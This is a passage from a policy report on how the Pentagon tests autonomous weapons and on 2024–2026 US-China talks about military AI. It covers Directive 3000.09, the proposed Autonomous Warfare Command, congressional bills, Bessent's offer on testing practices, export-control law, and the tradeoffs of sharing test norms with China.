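That month he also told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". The contract dispute left the testing rules unchanged, but if vendors can no longer keep their models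 out of weapons, more depends on the Pentagon's own tests.

Hegseth then reorganized the offices that buy and operate drones. He created a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, as Williams reported at the start of July (*Under new management*, 2026). On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer because, according to Oliverio (*Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026), the acquisition system could not keep up with the technology. In November he issued guidance to reform the slow approvals for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026).

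The new command is still a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo calls for the command to reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027. Its organizers are to discuss its buying powers with Congress by December 31 and nominate a commander by January 7. If Congress does not legislate, the organizers wrote, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned systems, and none of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing.

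The command would still have to follow the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), whose scope clause covers the combatant commands and every other organization in the Pentagon. But if the command buys its own weapons, it will presumably test them too, and its leaders will be under pressure to field them quickly. That makes an outside check on the tests more important.

### The testing office and Congress

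The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation provides that check, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The cut would probably reduce oversight more than it would reduce the number of trials. The Army could fly the launcher-hunting drone as often as before, but fewer people outside the Army would check whether the flights were realistic.

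Congress decides the final budget, and some of its members want stricter rules. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law, along with criteria for testing. The bill would make the same testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries. Human operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon. The Pentagon would have to record how the weapon selected its targets, collect data on failures and near misses in a central repository, and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

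The draft largely follows a Democratic bill, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. If it became law, the Pentagon could no longer drop these requirements simply by reissuing the directive. The House committee's weaker version tells the Pentagon to update its policy with many of the same issues in mind, but leaves most details to the department. When the Senate committee approved its text, Liang considered it uncertain whether Congress would pass it.

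### Whether the American example is weaker

Some members of Congress fear that the Pentagon will loosen its rules in order to move faster. In a June 12 letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried that the rewrite might compress testing, and that a badly tested weapon could then kill American troops, allied troops or civilians in a country that hosts US forces (Gallego 2026). That country might then restrict American bases or overflights. He added that an adversary might see this and trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. With the launcher-hunting drone, parking a decoy launcher beside an allied barracks might be enough.

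Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS reported on the letter the following week. His argument is about what a rewrite could do, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon has already relaxed its tests. However, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as reversing several Biden-era oversight requirements.

Others think the domestic rules are holding. A commentary in War on the Rocks notes that no autonomous weapon is exempt from the evaluation in Section 3. Vinh X. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that NSPM-11 should not be called "deregulation." Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not as concerned about an update because he trusts the military to put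 reliability first.

The military's interest in reliable weapons only partly substitutes for a rule that makes testers look for both missed targets and strikes on the wrong ones. Horowitz has a point, since troops do not want weapons that fail, but a commander in a hurry may care much more about a drone missing a launcher than about it hitting a fuel truck.

So far the text of the rules supports the second view, since no published order removes a testing requirement from Section 3. The proposed budget cut is the best evidence for the first. Neither side can cite test results, because the Pentagon does not publish them. Foreign governments can read the directive but cannot see how carefully the Pentagon applies it, so they are likely to judge the American example partly by the UN votes, the A Coruña decision and the budget. The "gold standard" argument that American diplomats made at the UN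 also relies on the directive, so a weaker update would make that argument harder to defend.

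## What Washington has offered China, 2024 to November 2026

The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI several times since 2024, but there is no public sign that Washington has offered Beijing methods or data for testing weapons. Washington came closest in November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced AI models.

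The Pentagon had earlier tried to put the risks of military AI on the agenda of defense talks with the PLA, but the PLA refused, according to Gregory Allen's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (2022). Allen used to work on AI strategy at the Pentagon.

### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

American diplomats and White House staff met a delegation led by China's Foreign Ministry in Geneva on May 14, 2024, for the two governments' first official talks on AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. Both governments described a general discussion of AI risks, and neither mentioned weapons testing. They held no second round before President Biden left office.

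Biden and Xi then met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". China's account of the meeting included the nuclear commitment too, so other countries can hold both governments to it. But the nuclear commitment does not cover the testing of software that advises the humans. A human could keep full control of the decision and still base it on a badly tested program's false warning of incoming missiles.

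Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". A commentary from Fudan University (2026) credits the meeting with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments. A contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum hosted by Stanford, notes that Washington relaxed some controls on AI chips but kept strict control of military technologies. There is no sign that the leaders discussed how either military tests its AI.

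### The September 2026 agreement

The next AI talks were part of trade negotiations. A few days before them, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. China's commerce ministry later said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade and finance officials do not test weapons, so these talks were an unlikely place to discuss how to test them.

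At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi set up a regular forum on AI. The White House calls it the SI Dialogue, after "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI, while Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. Both governments said they would use it to exchange views on "risks and benefits", in nearly identical statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

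The leaders also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other.

The two governments dealt with military contacts separately, agreeing to sign a memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention between their armed forces, according to a one-page Chinese statement described in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on military dialogue and crisis management as an effort to help keep the relationship stable.

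The memorandum seems a better place to discuss weapons testing than the SI Dialogue, because the people who test weapons work for the armed forces. But the Chinese statement gave few details, and ABC News does not report that either side raised testing. It is also unclear which channel the governments would use if a Chinese version of the launcher-hunting drone dived on an American truck. Bessent later described the AI channel as a way to report incidents involving a country's models, but those may or may not include models inside weapons.

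### The testing offer of November 10

Bessent made the most specific American offer in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said he expected the two governments to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before companies release them and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to the Reuters report in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings.

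The reference to "release" suggests he was thinking of models like those that AI companies offer to customers. Before a release, a company might check whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks or tries to get around its operators' restrictions. These tests are valuable, but they do not show whether a drone can tell a missile launcher from a fuel truck in fog.

The two kinds of testing overlap because troops already use commercial models to help identify targets. Bessent's offer resembles the first of the Pentagon's four testing frameworks, which covers the model itself. A Chinese military engineer might learn something from such an exchange, but would still have to work out how to test the finished weapon.

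"Best practices" is also vague. It could mean a norm, such as letting outside experts examine a model before release, or a method, such as a particular set of questions and a way to score the answers. The summary in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says the dialogue will include sharing "testing methods", which goes further than Bessent did.

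China had not publicly accepted the offer a week later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on November 17 that Beijing's summary of the planned dialogue did not list pre-release checks or human authority over consequential decisions. Neither government had publicly said who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident, or what the other side should do after an alert.

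The governments had promised another exchange in November but, as of November 17, had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and Trump and Xi did discuss AI there. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session that month or exchanged any testing practices.

### Shenzhen and the pledge on human involvement

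Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulations meant to control and suppress the technology. Three days before the meeting, his administration had announced tighter restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips.

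Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement, and does not mention military AI or testing.

Bessent went further on CNBC the next day, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three different ways, and the differences matter for a weapon like the launcher-hunting drone.

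| Bessent's wording | What it would mean for the drone | How Directive 3000.09 differs |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are involved in "any military decisions" made by AI | It could forbid the drone, if each dive counts as a decision | The drone may choose its target once an operator has activated it |
| AI is not "autonomous for major military actions" | It would probably allow a single drone, but perhaps not a large swarm | The rules apply to small attacks as well as major ones |
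| No "major military operation" starts without a human | It would allow any number of drones once a human had ordered the operation | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise judgment over the use of force, and not only over the start of an operation |

On the broadest reading, the pledge would require the United States to give up weapons that the Pentagon's own directive allows, which seems unlikely to be what Trump meant. On the narrowest reading, both militaries could comply without changing anything, because no government is known to let software start a major operation.

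"Involved" is also weaker than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". An officer who approves a list of 200 targets without reading it is still involved in the decision. The pledge as Bessent described it has no testing requirement, so a human could order an attack with drones that nobody had tested properly.

It would also be hard to hold China to the pledge. After the Lima meeting, both governments published the commitment on nuclear weapons, but Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting includes no similar commitment on other military decisions. Xi may well have agreed to one, since official summaries omit a lot. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on November 28 that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Trump and Xi may have another chance to explain it at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

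### What American law allows

If the leaders did decide to exchange information on weapons testing, American law would limit what the Pentagon could give. Congress dealt with military contacts in section 1201 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000. The section bars the Secretary of Defense from authorizing an exchange with the PLA if it would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of twelve subjects. Several of them could cover the testing of autonomous weapons:

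- joint warfighting experiments and other activities related to a transformation in warfare
- other advanced capabilities of the armed forces
- arms sales or transfers of military-related technology
- the release of classified or restricted information
- access to a Defense Department laboratory

Section 1201 allows some contact. It exempts search-and-rescue and humanitarian work, and otherwise leaves the Secretary to judge whether an exposure is inappropriate and would create a risk. The two militaries have held talks for years on avoiding collisions at sea and in the air. American officers could probably meet legally with the PLA to explain the published text of Directive 3000.09, because the PLA can already read it. Handing over the results of the drone's test flights would almost certainly be illegal. Disclosing the decoys and jamming signals used in those flights would probably be illegal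 too, because although they are test methods, they would also reveal an advanced capability.

The section applies to exchanges between the US armed forces and the PLA. It does not obviously cover a Treasury official discussing commercial models with China's commerce ministry, which may be one reason the SI Dialogue is easier to arrange than talks on weapons.

Companies and universities need a State Department license to export information required for testing a weapon, which the International Traffic in Arms Regulations treat as technical data. The department's policy is to refuse such licenses for China. A 1990 law, passed after the Tiananmen Square killings, also suspends arms export licenses for China unless the president reports to Congress that lifting the suspension is in the national interest.

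These regulations do not control information in the public domain, general scientific principles, or basic descriptions of what a weapon does. The Commerce Department's rules for technology with both civilian and military uses also generally exempt published information. So if the Pentagon approved a testing guide for unlimited public release, Chinese engineers could download it without anyone needing a license.

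Under US arms regulations, helping a foreigner test a weapon is a defense service that requires approval, even if all the information involved is public. An American contractor could publish a guide to testing drones, but could not legally coach a PLA laboratory through it without the State Department's permission, which the department would be expected to refuse.

The easiest legal way to share a test method with China is therefore to publish it for everyone. But Russia, Iran and North Korea could then read it too, and China would not have to give anything in return.

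### Fewer accidents and misread incidents

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Scharre, who worked on the 2012 version of the directive, and Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, make a case for more openness. They worry that competition could push militaries to field AI before it is ready, and that an accident could then escalate. They consider confidence-building measures including public statements about the importance of testing and greater transparency about how militaries test.

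Some Chinese experts have also supported talks. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US Marine general, argued in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020) that the two countries should discuss limits on military AI despite their rivalry. Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University have since proposed, with the American scholars Melanie Sisson and Colin Kahl, that the two governments exchange principles for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Chinese experts helped write the 2024 paper on test practices, so such an exchange is possible at least unofficially.

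Shared practices might also help with incidents that testing fails to prevent. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries share no criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no understanding of how to respond. EconoTimes reports that one side could then mistake a technical fault for an attack. If both militaries used the same categories for failures, a message that a drone had left its assigned area after losing its navigation signal would be easier to understand.

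If the PLA had convinced Washington that it tested its drones thoroughly, American officers might be less willing to accept that an attack was a malfunction. Better testing should make accidents rarer, but it could also make each real accident look more deliberate. Exchanging information about how systems can still fail after testing, as well as assurances that the tests are rigorous, would therefore help, but militaries have particularly good reasons to keep information about those failures secret.

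### Better weapons and exposed weaknesses

The most obvious objection to sharing testing norms is that good tests make weapons more effective. Suppose 1,000 Chinese drones search for launchers, 30 dive on the wrong object, and 200 overlook a launcher. If American test methods helped Chinese engineers halve both errors, 15 fewer drones would hit the wrong object, and 100 more would find a launcher, perhaps an American one. The United States would benefit from fewer mistaken attacks in peacetime, when the drones are only patrolling, but the improvement would probably leave it worse off in a war over Taiwan.

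Congress had a broader version of this worry when it passed section 1201, whose list covers much of what a foreign military could learn from watching American forces. Reuters reports that Bessent holds a similar view of commercial AI. He thinks American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, but he insists that this competition does not affect the pledge on military decisions.

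Supporters of sharing can point to the Cold War, when American officials let the Soviet Union know about the coded locks that prevented unauthorized use of US nuclear weapons. They wanted Soviet weapons to be secure too. A lock makes a warhead safer without making it more accurate, but a test used to train a drone to ignore fuel trucks also makes the drone better at finding launchers. The precedent therefore supports sharing tests of safety features, such as whether a drone turns back at the edge of its assigned area, more strongly than it supports sharing tests of the drone's target recognizer.

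Test methods could also expose American weaknesses, such as gaps in a set of decoys. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests that cooperation on AI could start with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, but he warns that distrust could hinder even that. He was not writing specifically about weapons. A similar exchange on weapons might cover how to count failures or design a simulation, but leave out the scenarios that a particular drone had failed.

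### The problem of verification

The United States would also have trouble checking whether China used what it learned, or whether the test results China gave in return were real. Scharre and Megan Lamberth discuss the general problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily see what a weapon's software will do, and its owner can change the software after they leave. Chinese test results might describe an old version of a drone, or one the PLA had prepared for the exchange.

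Washington has already published its testing norms, so it loses very little if China reads and ignores them. But if it traded real test data for false Chinese data, it would reveal its own weaknesses and might become too confident that Chinese drones were safe.

The PLA also has reasons for secrecy. If it thinks its systems are less reliable than American ones, being open about them would show a stronger rival where to attack. This might help explain the refusal Allen described in 2022, though Chinese capabilities have improved since. Beijing's complaints about American technology restrictions are another obstacle, and the chip rules announced just before the Shenzhen meeting will not have helped.

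The objections to sharing seem strong for test data and for the scenarios used to test particular weapons, but weak for norms. General testing methods are harder to judge. A procedure for checking that a drone stops when it loses contact with its operator would probably do more to prevent accidents than to help a military win battles, and the Pentagon could publish one without negotiating with the PLA.
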